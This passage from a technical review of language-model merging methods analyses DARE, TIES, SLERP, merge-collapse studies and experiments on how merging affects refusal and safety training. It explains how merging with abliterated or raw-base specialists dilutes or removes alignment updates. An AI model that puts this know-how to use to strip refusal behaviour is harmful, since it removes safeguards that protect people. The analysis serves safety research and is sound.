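which for n = 4,096 is about 5% at p = 0.9 and 16% at p = 0.99. Real contributions have mixed signs and partly cancel, which makes the relative error larger. The formula does suggest why wider networks should tolerate more dropping, and Yu and colleagues found that tolerance grew with model size. DARE could remove 90% of the changes from the models they tested without much loss, and up to 99% at 70 billion parameters. Dropping just 30% or 40% without rescaling made results noticeably worse.

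DARE depends on the weight changes being small. In the fine-tuned models that the paper examined, they were typically within 0.002. Continued pretraining, which trains a model on a lot more text, can produce changes of around 0.03, and DARE failed on changes that large. Dropping a fine-tuned model's weights, rather than the changes to them, was far more destructive, and removing 10% of them made performance collapse.

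For merging, the researchers applied DARE to each task vector and then combined the results with an existing method such as task arithmetic. They merged 13-billion-parameter models from a set of three, one each for following instructions, maths and code. Merging the instruction and maths models improved GSM8K performance by 3.18% over the maths model alone. Merging the instruction and code models improved performance on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, by 19.57% over the code model alone. Both results compare a merged model with one of the models it was made from, so they show that merging helped but not how much DARE contributed. The researchers also say that simple averaging already gave satisfactory results for models of this kind.

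The arithmetic also gives reasons to doubt that DARE removes much interference. If DARE leaves each task vector unchanged on average, it leaves their sum unchanged too:

E[θ_base + λΣτ̂_t] = θ_base + λΣτ_t

On average, DARE's random dropping and rescaling produces the task-arithmetic model. At a drop rate of p = 0.9, two task vectors both keep their change to a given weight only 1% of the time, so they rarely conflict directly. But the surviving changes are ten times as large, so to first order the coding changes still shift a maths answer by the same amount on average. Random dropping can make a difference only through non-linear effects or through how the next step handles the sparser vectors.

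A popular variant, DARE-TIES, feeds the vectors into the TIES vote. If random dropping replaces trimming, then at p = 0.9 most surviving entries have no opponent and win automatically. Take the first weight of the example, where the changes are 0.9 and −0.3. The survivors become 9 and −3, and the expected result is

0.09 × 9 + 0.09 × (−3) + 0.01 × 9 = 0.63.

Plain addition gives 0.6 and TIES gives 0.9. So at high drop rates, DARE undoes most of what the election was for.

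### Methods based on the geometry of the weights

SLERP, or spherical linear interpolation, merges two models by moving along an arc instead of a straight line. If Ω is the angle between two vectors of weights, the point a fraction t of the way from A to B is

[sin((1 − t)Ω)/sin Ω] θ_A + [sin(tΩ)/sin Ω] θ_B.

When two vectors have equal length, SLERP preserves that length, whereas averaging gives a shorter vector, only 71% as long if the two are perpendicular. But two fine-tuned copies of one model usually have almost the same weights, so the angle between them is tiny and SLERP gives nearly the same result as a plain average.

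Other methods treat the change in each layer as a matrix ΔW and split it into singular components, ΔW = UΣVᵀ. Each component pairs one input direction with one output direction, and its singular value in Σ gives its strength. Crisostomi argues that task vectors inherit a low-rank structure from gradients, so a few components account for most of the change. His thesis presents TSV-Merge, which keeps each task's strongest components, makes them as close to perpendicular across tasks as possible, and recombines them. Iso-C adds the task vectors, then replaces all the singular values in a layer with their mean so that no direction dominates. Subspace Boosting raises only the weak singular values, up to a cutoff. These methods can capture overlaps between directions that comparing signs weight by weight would miss, but researchers developed and tested them mostly on image models and small language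 models.

### The 2024 study of merging at scale

Many of the early results came from models with fewer than seven billion parameters. In *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?*, Yadav, Vu and colleagues (2024) studied models with up to 64 billion. Prateek Yadav had also led the work on TIES, so the study is unlikely to be biased against it.

The researchers fully fine-tuned PaLM-2, a Google language model, for eight kinds of task, including summarisation, sentiment analysis and several forms of question answering. They fine-tuned both the pretrained model and an instruction-tuned version at four sizes (1, 8, 24 and 64 billion parameters), which produced 64 specialised models. They then merged two, four, six or eight models at a time using averaging, task arithmetic, TIES and DARE-TIES. They tested each setting with three random selections of tasks, for a total of 384 merges.

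The choice of base made a large difference. With task arithmetic and eight-billion-parameter models, merges from the raw base kept 66% of the specialists' performance with two parents and 39% with eight. Merges from the instruction-tuned base kept 91% and 86%. Larger models also merged better, with a few exceptions. On kinds of task that none of the parents had learned, merges of more than six large instruction-tuned specialists outperformed a model trained jointly on the original eight kinds of task.

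At 64 billion parameters with the instruction-tuned base, all four methods performed about equally well on both the parents' own tasks and new ones, even though plain averaging does nothing about conflicting signs or dilution. The paper hypothesises that models this large have so much spare capacity relative to their fine-tuning data that the choice of merging method stops mattering. The results would also fit the simpler view that a large model needs only a small weight change to perform a familiar task. The study used ordinary language tests, and instruction tuning isn't the same as safety training, so the results don't show how merging affects refusal.

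### Merging models found in the wild

The specialist models in these studies had clearly separate tasks and a common training recipe, which models on public hubs often lack. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) took four aligned chat models as bases (Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 8B) and downloaded twelve fine-tuned versions of each from Hugging Face, for purposes including finance, Italian, theorem proving and home automation.

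They merged random subsets of two, four, six, eight and ten versions, with 15 subsets of each size, and also merged all twelve. They used the same subsets for every method and scored the results on 16 general benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. The table gives the average difference from the base model in percentage points, across all four bases. Model Stock moves the base model's weights towards the average of the fine-tuned models, and moves them less the more their task vectors diverge.

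| Method | 2 models | 6 models | 12 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | −0.02 | +0.74 | +1.02 |
| TIES | +0.11 | +0.18 | +0.13 |
| Model Stock | +0.02 | +0.09 | +0.13 |
| Task arithmetic with Subspace Boosting | −4.52 | −0.37 | +1.07 |
| TIES with Subspace Boosting | +0.06 | +0.31 | +0.36 |
| TSV-Merge | −1.41 | −2.04 | −2.36 |
| Iso-C | −0.47 | −1.97 | −5.36 |

The individual fine-tuned models scored 1.11 points below their bases on average, and only a quarter of them beat their base. But every task arithmetic merge of six or more of these models beat the base, a gain similar to that from a model soup.

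The paper also claims that task arithmetic beat the best individual version for three of the four bases. That claim is harder to trust because the table behind it contradicts itself. For every base, some individual versions score higher than the supposed best one, including 75% of those for Qwen3 4B.

"Task arithmetic" in this study also changed the base model less than adding the task vectors would, because the software divided their sum by the number of vectors. With λ = 1, the method was a plain average. The task vectors were nearly perpendicular, and the average of twelve perpendicular vectors of equal length is only 29% as long as one of them, so the merged model stayed close to its base. When the researchers turned off the division, accuracy fell rapidly as they raised λ.

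TIES had the opposite problem, because its vote prevents opposing changes from cancelling. In the four-weight example, the plain average has length 0.58, while the TIES result has length 1.17, longer than either parent's task vector. Hitit and colleagues found that TIES got steadily worse as λ rose from 0.1 to 1.9, so they used 0.1 in the main comparison. At this setting TIES barely changed the base model, which explains its flat scores. They suspect that in a random collection of models, the large changes that win the vote don't belong to any common skill, so forcing them to agree mostly amplifies noise.

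TSV-Merge and Iso-C moved much further from the base, often by 100 to 300 and by more than 300 for the two 8-billion-parameter models, whereas the other methods generally stayed below 50. The researchers conclude that leaving the region of low loss around the base causes the damage. This is plausible, but distance can't be the full explanation, because task arithmetic with Subspace Boosting also stayed close to the base and still lost 4.52 points when merging two models.

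A smaller experiment used better-matched parents. For each Qwen model, the researchers merged three medical versions, three maths versions, and all six together. With both TIES and task arithmetic, the six-parent merges scored almost the same on medical and maths questions as the merges within one field. So the poor results for TIES in the main test may be specific to random collections of models. The main test also measured general ability, which a method can preserve by barely changing the base. TIES was designed to keep each parent's special skill, which the main test didn't measure.

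None of the 16 benchmarks tested refusal, even though every twelve-model merge included at least one "abliterated" model, which had been deliberately edited to stop it refusing. Merging raised general ability by about one point, but its effect on safety behaviour is unknown.

### How much sign conflicts explain

The number of sign conflicts doesn't measure how sensitive the skills are to the weights involved. Yadav and colleagues found conflicts even between models fine-tuned on the same task, the setting where model soups work well. Two task vectors can also interfere without any sign conflicts, as in the earlier example of orthogonal vectors.

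There is little direct evidence that handling conflicts better helps more when there are more of them. *Bridging Training and Merging Through Momentum-Aware Optimization* merged six pairs of GLUE tasks with TIES and with its own method, which also uses information from training. The correlation between a pair's conflict rate and the gain over TIES was 0.19, which was not statistically significant. Because there were only six pairs and their conflict rates were nearly identical, the comparison was very unlikely to reveal a relationship, so the result is weak evidence either way.

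Counting signs also ignores how large the disagreement is. *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) replaces the count with a continuous measure. For each weight, it divides the square of the average change by the average of the squared changes:

coherence = (mean of τ_t)² / mean of (τ_t²)

The result is 1 if all the models make the same change and 0 if their changes cancel. In the four-weight example, the values are 0.20, 0.20, 0.99 and 0. Changes of 0.9 and 0.01 agree in sign, while changes of 0.9 and −0.01 conflict, but the two pairs have almost the same coherence, 0.51 and 0.49. That seems closer to the truth than the difference in sign, because the second model hardly changed the weight in either case. The paper presents disagreement between weights only as a proxy for interference between tasks. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) raises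 the broader objection that conflict-resolving methods rely on assumptions about where interference lies.

The experiment with jointly trained signs is still good evidence that signs matter, at least in small models with many tasks. The later studies suggest that signs matter less in large instruction-tuned models, and that the size of the merged change deserves at least as much attention.

Weight changes that don't conflict may be more dangerous for refusal than those that do. Suppose a coding model fine-tuned from an aligned chat model has lost some refusals through a change of −0.3 to one weight, which a maths model left alone. Averaging the two models halves the change to −0.15. If the change is large enough to survive trimming, TIES with λ = 1 keeps all of it, because no other model changed the weight in the opposite direction. The rule that keeps a specialist's skill from being diluted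 therefore also preserves its loss of refusal.

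## Merges that lose a skill: collapse in large models and the Gemma refusal experiment

A merged model can keep most of its parents' skills nearly intact but lose one completely. Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) call this merging collapse. In *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, they compared losses task by task because an average over tasks hides such failures.

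### Some tasks collapse under almost every method

The researchers fine-tuned Llama, Qwen and T5 models, with roughly 300 million to 14 billion parameters, separately on each of eight GLUE tasks. They merged the eight fine-tuned versions of each model using averaging, task arithmetic, TIES, DARE and SLERP. The table gives accuracy in percent on five of the tasks for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Task | Specialist | Averaging | TIES | DARE |
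|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment of a sentence) | 96.0 | 94.5 | 94.4 | 0.0 |
| RTE (does one text imply another?) | 89.9 | 88.1 | 89.5 | 47.7 |
| MRPC (are two sentences paraphrases?) | 88.0 | 74.0 | 55.4 | 31.6 |
| QQP (are two questions duplicates?) | 88.0 | 63.2 | 63.2 | 63.2 |
| WNLI (what does a pronoun refer to?) | 78.9 | 19.7 | 16.9 | 43.7 |

These numbers conceal different kinds of failure. All five methods scored exactly 63.2% on QQP, which is about the share of question pairs in that dataset that aren't duplicates, so the merged models probably gave the same answer every time. SST-2 has only two possible answers, so DARE's score of zero suggests that the model had stopped producing valid ones. WNLI also has two answers, and a score of 19.7% is far worse than guessing. (The WNLI test has only 71 questions, so small differences there mean little.)

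The same thing happened with randomly chosen tasks. Cao and colleagues formed 25 groups of eight LoRA adapters for Mistral-7B and merged each group. In two thirds of the groups, the merged model lost more than 30% of the specialist's performance on its worst-hit task. Only one merged model stayed within 10% of the specialist's performance on every task.

Losses differed strongly between tasks but not significantly between methods, and the paper concludes that collapse depends on the tasks. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because a non-significant result doesn't show that the method is irrelevant. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average loss was 66% with DARE and 22% with plain averaging. *Demystifying Mergeability* (2026) also found that success depends on the method. It used 28 measurements of each pair of image models to predict how well the pair would merge, and the most informative measurements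 varied between merging methods. Some tasks seem to lose performance under almost any method, but a bad method can also harm others.

### Weight conflicts or differences in representation

To find out what predicts the losses, Cao and colleagues merged all 28 pairs of their eight Qwen2.5-3B specialists. They calculated four measures of conflict between the weights of each pair, including the share of opposite signs and the cosine between the task vectors. They also compared the models' hidden states, the numbers a network computes internally on the way to an answer:

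1. Take five examples from each of the eight tasks.
2. Run both specialists on all 40 examples and record their last-layer hidden states.
3. Calculate the average distance between the two sets of hidden states.

None of the weight measures had a significant correlation with the loss for any merging method. The hidden-state measure did for every method except DARE, with p-values between 0.001 and 0.006. (A p-value is the chance of a correlation at least this strong if there were no real relationship.)

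The gap between the hidden-state and weight measures is smaller than the p-values suggest. With 28 pairs, a p-value of 0.001 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.59, and 0.085, the best result for a weight measure, corresponds to about 0.33. The pairs also aren't independent, because they share only eight models. Still, comparing hidden states seems a sensible check, and it requires running the parent models but not building the merge.

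In the eight-task merge, QQP and WNLI were the two specialists whose hidden states differed most from the rest. When the researchers replaced the worst task in one of the adapter groups with tasks that had more similar hidden states, the largest loss fell from 70.8% to 17.8% and 19.1%. This is weak support for the hidden-state measure, because removing the worst task would probably have reduced the largest loss regardless of what replaced it.

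### What the theoretical bound says

Cao and colleagues also offer a theorem. Let Δ be the largest distance between any two parents' hidden states, calculated as the root mean square over a common set of inputs. Every merged model must then have a mean squared distance of at least

Δ²/4

from at least one parent. The reason is simple: if two points are Δ apart, no third point can be closer than Δ/2 to both. The theorem also states that some weighted average of the parents comes within

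Δ² × d / (2(d + 1))

of all of them, where d is the number of values in a hidden state. For a large d this is about Δ²/2.

The paper's introduction says that no weighted average can go below the larger figure, but the theorem states that some weighted average can reach it. The proof also uses different averaging weights for different inputs, which a real merge can't do. Treating each parent's hidden states on all inputs as a single long vector avoids this problem and gives Δ² × (N − 1)/(2N) for N parents, which is Δ²/4 for two parents and about 0.44Δ² for eight.

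Even with this correction, the theorem doesn't explain collapse. The Δ²/4 floor applies to any model, including a jointly trained one that performs every task well. It measures closeness to each parent on all inputs, whereas a useful merged model needs to resemble its maths parent only on maths. The theorem also assumes that every weighted average of the parents has a low training loss, which rules out collapse from the start.

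### Forecasting one parent's effect on another

A more direct approach is to calculate how one task vector changes another task's answers. In the earlier first-order expansion, this effect is the term ∇f(x_maths)·τ_coding. Hidekel and Raviv (2026), in *Watch Where You Linearize*, calculate it before merging, but take the gradient at the fine-tuned maths model instead of the base.

In their main experiment, on CLIP models for six image tasks, they added 40% of one task vector to another task's specialist. The resulting loss of accuracy correlated at 0.75 with their forecast, but only at 0.12 with the cosine between the task vectors. The forecast was much more accurate when they used the specialist's gradient instead of the base model's. For a 20% addition, the cosine between the forecast and actual changes in the outputs was 0.95 with the specialist's gradient and 0.12 with the base model's.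 This difference appeared within the first few dozen steps of fine-tuning.

For complete merges of all six tasks, estimates from one gradient missed the accuracy by 3.5 to 11.8 points, depending on the merging method. Using two gradients along the path from the specialist to the merged model reduced the error to between 1.1 and 3.2 points. In small language-model pilots, the base model's gradient was partly informative, so this failure may be less severe outside image models.

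### Merges that fall below their base model

Cao and colleagues compared merged models with their specialists, while *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models* examines when a merge is worse than the base model. The study calls a merge destructive if it averages more than 10 points below the base on six general benchmarks or has a perplexity above 100. Of 22 merges from four model families, seven were destructive, and the other fifteen scored close to their base or above it.

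The predictor starts from the variance of the task vectors at each weight:

I = mean of τ_t² − (mean of τ_t)²

If K parents have independent random disturbances with this variance, their average has a disturbance of √(I/K). Multiplying by c, the coefficient applied to the averaged vector, gives the score:

score = c × √(Ī/K),

where Ī is the average of I over the merged weights. A threshold on this score flagged five of the seven destructive merges and none of the harmless ones. With the threshold fixed, the researchers predicted the outcomes of 14 merges before evaluating them and got 12 right. A higher rate of sign conflicts went, if anything, with harmless merges.

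This fits the weak results for weight conflicts in the GLUE study. All four of those measures are ratios or cosines, so doubling both task vectors leaves them unchanged but doubles the new score. The total size of the weight changes separated destructive from harmless merges almost perfectly. Larger changes probably also push hidden states further apart, so the hidden-state measure may have worked partly because it also reflects size.

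The clearest evidence that size matters comes from two specialists that the researchers trained from the pretrained base model Qwen2.5-1.5B, one on Japanese web text and the other on biomedical abstracts. After a billion tokens each, merging them did no harm. The researchers then trained both for up to another billion tokens at five times the learning rate. This improved each specialist on its own material but made the two worse candidates for merging, and their average now scored 20.3 points below the base model.

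Both incorrect predictions were for merges that the score had classified as safe. One merge combined a Qwen coding model with its instruction-tuned version, and performance fell from the base's 68.1 to 39.3, so merging even closely related models can severely reduce performance.

The paper's repair method, PRISM, averages the task vectors, then shrinks every change in a layer by the same amount, setting changes smaller than that amount to zero. The amount depends on the variance in that layer. For the maths and coding versions of Qwen2.5-7B, plain averaging scored 49.5, PRISM 67.8 and the raw pretrained base 68.0. PRISM reached its score by keeping a change only 2.2% as long as the plain average. When the researchers scaled the plain average down to the same length, it scored 68.1.

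Such a small change preserves the base model's abilities better than the specialists' skills. PRISM scored 30.2% on a set of difficult maths problems, compared with the maths specialist's 53.6%, although it beat both the base and the scaled-down average on one set of coding tests. It also didn't repair the two missed merges, because it switches off when few of the differences between parents come from opposing changes. The study didn't measure safety behaviour.

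### One parent with a much larger task vector

Yoshida, Naraki and colleagues tested task vectors of unequal length in *DisTaC* (2025). They fine-tuned CLIP on eight image tasks, then retrained one specialist at ten times the learning rate, which made its task vector five to seven times longer. They repeated this for each task in turn. One oversized vector among the eight lowered the average accuracy of task arithmetic from 70.4% to 63.6%. Accuracy with TIES fell further, from 74.0% to 59.1%, as one might expect, since TIES resolves sign conflicts by size.

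The paper explains the damage geometrically. If two task vectors are orthogonal and the first has δ times the length of the second, the cosines between their sum and each vector are

cos(sum, τ_1) = δ/√(1 + δ²) and cos(sum, τ_2) = 1/√(1 + δ²).

For a ratio of one to five, these are 0.20 and 0.98, so the sum points almost entirely along the larger vector. The smaller vector is still in the sum at full strength despite its low cosine. The damage must therefore come from the larger vector's effect on the smaller task's inputs, which grows with that vector's length, or from a method such as TIES that discards the smaller changes.

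Developers can shrink the larger vector before merging. *Task Alignment* (2026) describes a simple version for image models, which scales every task vector down to the length of the shortest and then averages them. Shrinking may weaken the specialist, so Yoshida and colleagues add distillation, training the shrunken model to reproduce the original specialist's outputs on unlabelled images. After 500 training steps and a new merge, task arithmetic recovered to 70.0% and TIES to 73.1%. They recommend shrinking the long vectors rather than stretching the short ones, because tripling a task vector made its specialist worse than the base model on every task.

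Models that make less confident predictions also merge badly. When the researchers trained all eight specialists with label smoothing, which discourages a model from giving any answer a probability near 1, accuracy after merging with task arithmetic fell to 51.0%, even though the individual specialists were as accurate as before. Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers, and the paper's language experiments tested only classification.

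### Training parents to interfere less

Ordinary fine-tuning gives a coding model no reason to leave its answers to maths questions alone. Ramesh, Stoica and colleagues propose a short extra round of training that does, in *Learning Not to Interfere* (2026). For each finished parent i, they adjust the task vector τ to minimise

L_i(τ) = (distance from parent i on its own inputs) + λ × (distance from the base on the other tasks' inputs).

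The distances compare the probabilities the models assign to each possible output. The first term preserves the parent's skill, and the second trains the parent to behave like the base on all other inputs. Together, they make weight disentanglement a training objective. The inputs need no labels, and each parent can be trained separately.

In an image experiment that isolates the effect well, the researchers added the task vectors of seven other specialists at full strength to a specialist in reading house numbers, and its accuracy fell from 97.6% to 41.0%. With the adapted versions of the same seven vectors, its accuracy was 94.9%.

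Gains in language models were smaller. Ramesh and colleagues merged five specialists built from the aligned chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one each for instruction following, code, maths, safety and multilingual reasoning. With task arithmetic, adaptation raised the average score from 65.1 to 66.9. Most of this gain came from instruction following, which rose from 48.8 to 55.1, still short of the specialist's 60.8. The safety score rose from 90.9 to 92.0 for Llama but fell from 93.4 to 91.7 for a similar set of Gemma models.

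The method is less convenient than ordinary merging because it needs example inputs from every task and 500 training steps per language model. Those inputs may be impossible to get if one parent was trained on confidential records. The main experiments used the test questions, without their answers, as the example inputs. In an image experiment, separate validation inputs gave most of the same benefit, so the gains don't seem to depend on using test inputs.

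If the base is an aligned chat model, the second term could also protect refusal. Including harmful requests among the other tasks' inputs would train a coding or maths parent to answer them as the base does. The Llama experiment trained the four parents that didn't specialise in safety this way on the safety inputs, but the changes in the safety score were too small to show how much it helped.

### The Gemma experiment: grading harm and refusing it

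Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, combined two skills that both concern safety. They started from Gemma-3-1B-IT, an aligned chat model with a billion parameters, and fine-tuned all the weights of two copies:

- The grading parent learned to rate medical prompts on a four-level scale of harmfulness. Its training data came from CARES, a set of direct, disguised and role-play prompts.
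- The refusing parent learned to refuse adversarial prompts, using WildJailbreak, a large collection of prompts written to get around a model's safety training.

They merged the two with a coefficient of 0.5 for each. All figures in the table are percentages. The last column shows the rate of unnecessary refusals, so lower is better.

| Model | Correct harm grades | Adversarial prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
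|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.3 | 28.7 | 7.1 |
| Grading parent | 77.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Refusing parent | 0.8 | 88.0 | 26.2 |
| Averaging | 12.7 | 81.1 | 19.0 |
| SLERP | 12.9 | 81.2 | 19.5 |
| TIES | 0.6 | 82.2 | 25.7 |
| DARE-TIES | 0.8 | 85.3 | 27.1 |

All four merges kept most of the refusal skill but lost nearly all of the ability to grade how harmful a request is. A developer who tested only refusal would pick DARE-TIES, which has almost no grading ability and refuses more than a quarter of harmless prompts. A medical assistant needs some sense of how harmful a request is to do more than answer or decline, such as giving general information with a warning.

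The merged models kept some ability to distinguish between prompts, however. The averaged model's refusal rate was 62.1 percentage points higher on adversarial prompts than on harmless ones, almost the same gap as the refusing parent's 61.8. It kept that parent's coarse distinction between prompts to answer and prompts to refuse, along with many of the parent's mistakes, but lost the finer distinction between degrees of harm.

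The low grading scores may also overstate how much the models have forgotten. Random guessing among four grades would score about 25%, so a model that scores 0.6% is probably not giving usable grades. The base model scores 0.3%, presumably because nobody has taught it the grading format. A merged model might still represent how harmful a prompt is but answer with a refusal instead of a grade. Examining its hidden states could distinguish this from a loss of the ability to recognise harm.

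Grading and refusing are also harder to combine than maths and coding, because they are competing responses to similar prompts. The grading parent refused only 0.8% of adversarial prompts, far fewer than the base model did. A model with both skills would have to infer from the instructions which response the user wants. The experiment didn't include a model trained on both skills together, so it doesn't show whether a model this small could do this.

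### Why refusal won

The two task vectors have a cosine of 0.011, so they are almost orthogonal and don't oppose each other overall. But in every layer, the refusal vector is four to five times as long as the grading vector, with lengths of 0.84 to 1.41 compared with 0.20 to 0.35. Choudhary and colleagues attribute this difference to the training data. The refusing parent had about 262,000 examples and the grading parent about 9,000, so with the same number of passes through the data, the refusing parent received roughly 29 times as many updates.

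TIES and DARE-TIES settle each sign conflict in favour of the larger change, which came from the refusal vector in 73.5% of conflicts. This plausibly explains why these two methods retained almost no grading skill. SLERP matched plain averaging, as expected for two models so close together.

Size explains the failure in grading less fully for averaging, which keeps half of each vector rather than selecting the larger change. Grading might have failed because the refusal vector disrupted it, or because half of the grading vector isn't enough. Testing θ_base + 0.5τ_grading on its own would distinguish these two causes, but the paper doesn't report this test.

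The researchers also looked for the damage in the model's 104 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. For each model, they searched for a small set of heads that was enough to maintain its performance. The grading parent needed 76 heads and the refusing parent 63, with 46 in common. After averaging, the merged model still needed 82% of the heads that only refusal had needed and 43% of those that only grading had needed. With DARE-TIES, the figures were 29% for refusal and 60% for grading, yet that model refused the most and graded hardly anything. The heads that remain in use are therefore a poor guide to which skill survives.

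### The rerun with equal data

To separate the effect of the vector's size from that of the amount of data, the researchers retrained the refusing parent on only 9,000 examples, kept the same grading parent, and repeated all four merges. The share of the refusing parent's weight changes above 0.002 fell from 0.10% to 0.002%.

| Model | Correct harm grades | Adversarial prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
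|---|---|---|---|
| New refusing parent | 0.4 | 77.0 | 30.9 |
| Averaging | 10.5 | 58.8 | 18.1 |
| SLERP | 10.5 | 58.8 | 18.1 |
| TIES | 0.4 | 69.2 | 20.9 |
| DARE-TIES | 20.0 | 29.2 | 7.6 |

DARE-TIES reversed its earlier outcome, with the best grading of any merge and the weakest refusal. Choudhary and colleagues take this as causal support for the size explanation. But the result looks less like a recovery of grading when compared with the base model, which refused 28.7% of adversarial prompts and 7.1% of harmless ones. The new merge has almost exactly the same refusal rates, so it lost practically everything the refusing parent had learned, and its grading score of 20.0% is still below chance.

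The results from the other methods count against the size explanation. If the large refusal vector had been suppressing grading, a smaller one should have improved it, but grading got slightly worse under averaging, SLERP and TIES. The rerun also changed more than the vector's size. The new refusing parent had seen less varied data and, on its own, refused 77.0% of adversarial prompts instead of 88.0%. The results therefore can't show which of these differences weakened refusal in the merged models.

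The paper suggests, as future work, merging the original full-data models after scaling their task vectors to equal length. That would hold the data constant, but shrinking the refusal vector might itself weaken refusal. Restoring the shrunken parent by distillation before merging, as Yoshida and colleagues did with image models, would be a cleaner test. Trying several merge coefficients would also help, since equal weighting may be a poor choice for these parents.

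So far the result comes from one pair of skills in one one-billion-parameter model, and larger models have often merged better on ordinary tasks. The researchers didn't test general abilities such as reasoning, and they measured the 81–85% refusal rate with a static test.

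## An aligned model merged with a specialist that refuses less

In the Gemma experiment, both parents came from an aligned chat model, and one had extra training in refusal. People who merge models often take a greater risk by combining a chat model that usually refuses harmful requests with a downloaded specialist that often doesn't. Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) studied this combination in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* and were, to their knowledge, the first to evaluate the safety of merged models. Their models are old now, but the arithmetic that probably explains their results also applies to newer ones.

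### Two pairs of parents

One pair combined Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, a chat model from Mistral AI, with MAmmoTH2-7B, a specialist in maths and science. The other combined Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct with OpenBioLLM-8B, a biomedical specialist. The researchers gave each model 1,733 unsafe prompts, and the classifier Llama Guard 2 labelled each answer safe or unsafe. The table gives the percentage of safe answers, and the attack success rate is 100 minus that percentage.

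| Pair | Aligned parent | Specialist | Merged with TIES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral and MAmmoTH2 | 91.5 | 64.8 | 72.7 |
| Llama 3 and OpenBioLLM | 97.9 | 48.3 | 89.3 |

Each merged model was less safe than its aligned parent. The Llama merge gave about 185 unsafe answers, compared with about 36 from Llama 3, although 89.3% of its answers were safe. The Mistral merge gave about 473 unsafe answers, compared with 147 from its aligned parent.

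The paper's subtitle, "One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch", fits the Mistral merge better than the Llama merge. The Mistral merge scored below its parents' average of 78.2, while the Llama merge scored well above its parents' average of 73.1, even though its specialist, OpenBioLLM, was the less safe of the two. A specialist's own safety score is therefore a poor predictor of how much it will reduce the merged model's safety.

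### How a merge can dilute safety training

One likely mechanism follows from the merge formula. (This is a derivation, which the experiment didn't test directly.) Suppose both parents started from the same raw pretrained model θ_0. Chat and safety training added τ_align to produce the aligned parent, and specialist training added τ_skill to produce the other:

θ_aligned = θ_0 + τ_align and θ_specialist = θ_0 + τ_skill

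Hammoud and colleagues define the base as one of the models in the merge. If the aligned parent is the base, the specialist's task vector is

θ_specialist − θ_aligned = τ_skill − τ_align,

and adding it with coefficient λ gives

θ_merged = θ_0 + τ_align + λ(τ_skill − τ_align) = θ_0 + (1 − λ)τ_align + λτ_skill.

With λ = 0.5, the merged model keeps only half of the safety update, because the task vector that adds the skill also subtracts the chat model's training. Song and Zheng list subtracting an alignment vector among the ways someone could misuse task arithmetic. Here, someone trying to add a skill does the same thing by accident and at partial strength.

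Adding a second specialist that also came from the raw model reduces the coefficient on the safety update further, to 1 − λ_1 − λ_2. If λ_1 and λ_2 are both 0.5, the merged model retains none of the safety update.

TIES changes the pattern of safety loss. With an aligned base and one specialist, there is only one task vector, so TIES has no sign conflicts to resolve and only trims. At its usual settings (k = 20 and λ = 1), a fifth of the weights take the specialist's values and the rest keep the aligned model's. But trimming keeps the largest differences, and some may be large because of safety training, so TIES can remove some of the strongest safety updates. For example, if chat training raised a weight by 0.8 and specialist training never changed it, the difference is −0.8. That difference survives trimming, and the merge resets the weight to its pretrained value.

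Merging need not dilute the alignment change. With the raw model as the base, the merged model is θ_0 + λ_1τ_align + λ_2τ_skill, and λ_1 can stay at 1 whatever the value of λ_2, although the two changes may still interfere. Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues, in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, interpolate between these two vectors to make specialists safer. If the specialist had been fine-tuned from the aligned model instead, τ_align would cancel out of its task vector.

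Some independent evidence suggests that dilution alone can reduce safety. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merged instruction-tuned Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B models with their own base models. These merges contain no specialist skill, so they isolate the term (1 − λ)τ_align. As the share of base weights rose, the merged models produced toxic text more readily. Their scores on ToxiGen, a test of toxic output, fell and then levelled off near the base models' scores of roughly 43–60%. Scores on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, hardly changed.

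The study also argues that such a blend is at least as safe as the raw model, which anyone can already download. I'm not convinced, because a blend with half of its chat training might follow harmful instructions more competently than the raw model while refusing few of them.

### Did the specialists come from raw models?

The derivation depends on which models the specialists were trained from, which their developers have published. For *MAmmoTH2*, Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained raw pretrained models on ten million questions and answers extracted from web pages. TIGER-Lab's model cards for *MAmmoTH2* and its extended version, *MAmmoTH2 7B Plus*, also give the original Mistral as the base. MAmmoTH2 never had Mistral's chat training, so its score of 64.8% doesn't reflect refusals that it once had and lost.

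But the two Mistral models don't have quite the same ancestor. Mistral AI's *Model Card for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2* names version 0.2 of the pretrained model as the starting point. That version dropped sliding-window attention, which limits how far back each layer looks, and set a constant in the encoding of word positions to 1,000,000. MAmmoTH2-7B has a sliding window of 4,096 tokens and a constant of 10,000, so it evidently comes from version 0.1. If δ is the difference between the two pretrained versions, the merged model is

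θ_merged = θ_0 + (1 − λ)(δ + τ_align) + λτ_skill,

where θ_0 is now version 0.1. The merge dilutes the version change along with the safety update. It also has to use a single value of the positional constant, although its parents learned with values a hundred times apart.

The Llama pair fits the derivation better. Yue and colleagues describe Llama-3-8B-Instruct as tuned from the raw Llama 3 model, and the card *Llama3 OpenBioLLM 8B*, by aaditya (the account of Ankit Pal at Saama AI Labs), lists raw Meta-Llama-3-8B as that model's starting point. But OpenBioLLM's training included direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour the better-ranked of two answers. Its τ_skill could therefore include some safety training, but with a score of 48.3% there can't be much.

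So dilution is a plausible cause in both pairs, and the version mismatch may explain why the Mistral merge lost more. Mistral's refusals may also have been fragile to begin with. Mistral AI warns in its model card that the chat model has no moderation mechanisms, and a Mistral model lost refusal easily in Chen and colleagues' noise tests. The specialists' training differed too. MAmmoTH2 received about 39,000 updates (two passes over ten million examples in batches of 512), whereas OpenBioLLM's developer trained a LoRA adapter. Two pairs are too few to separate these explanations.

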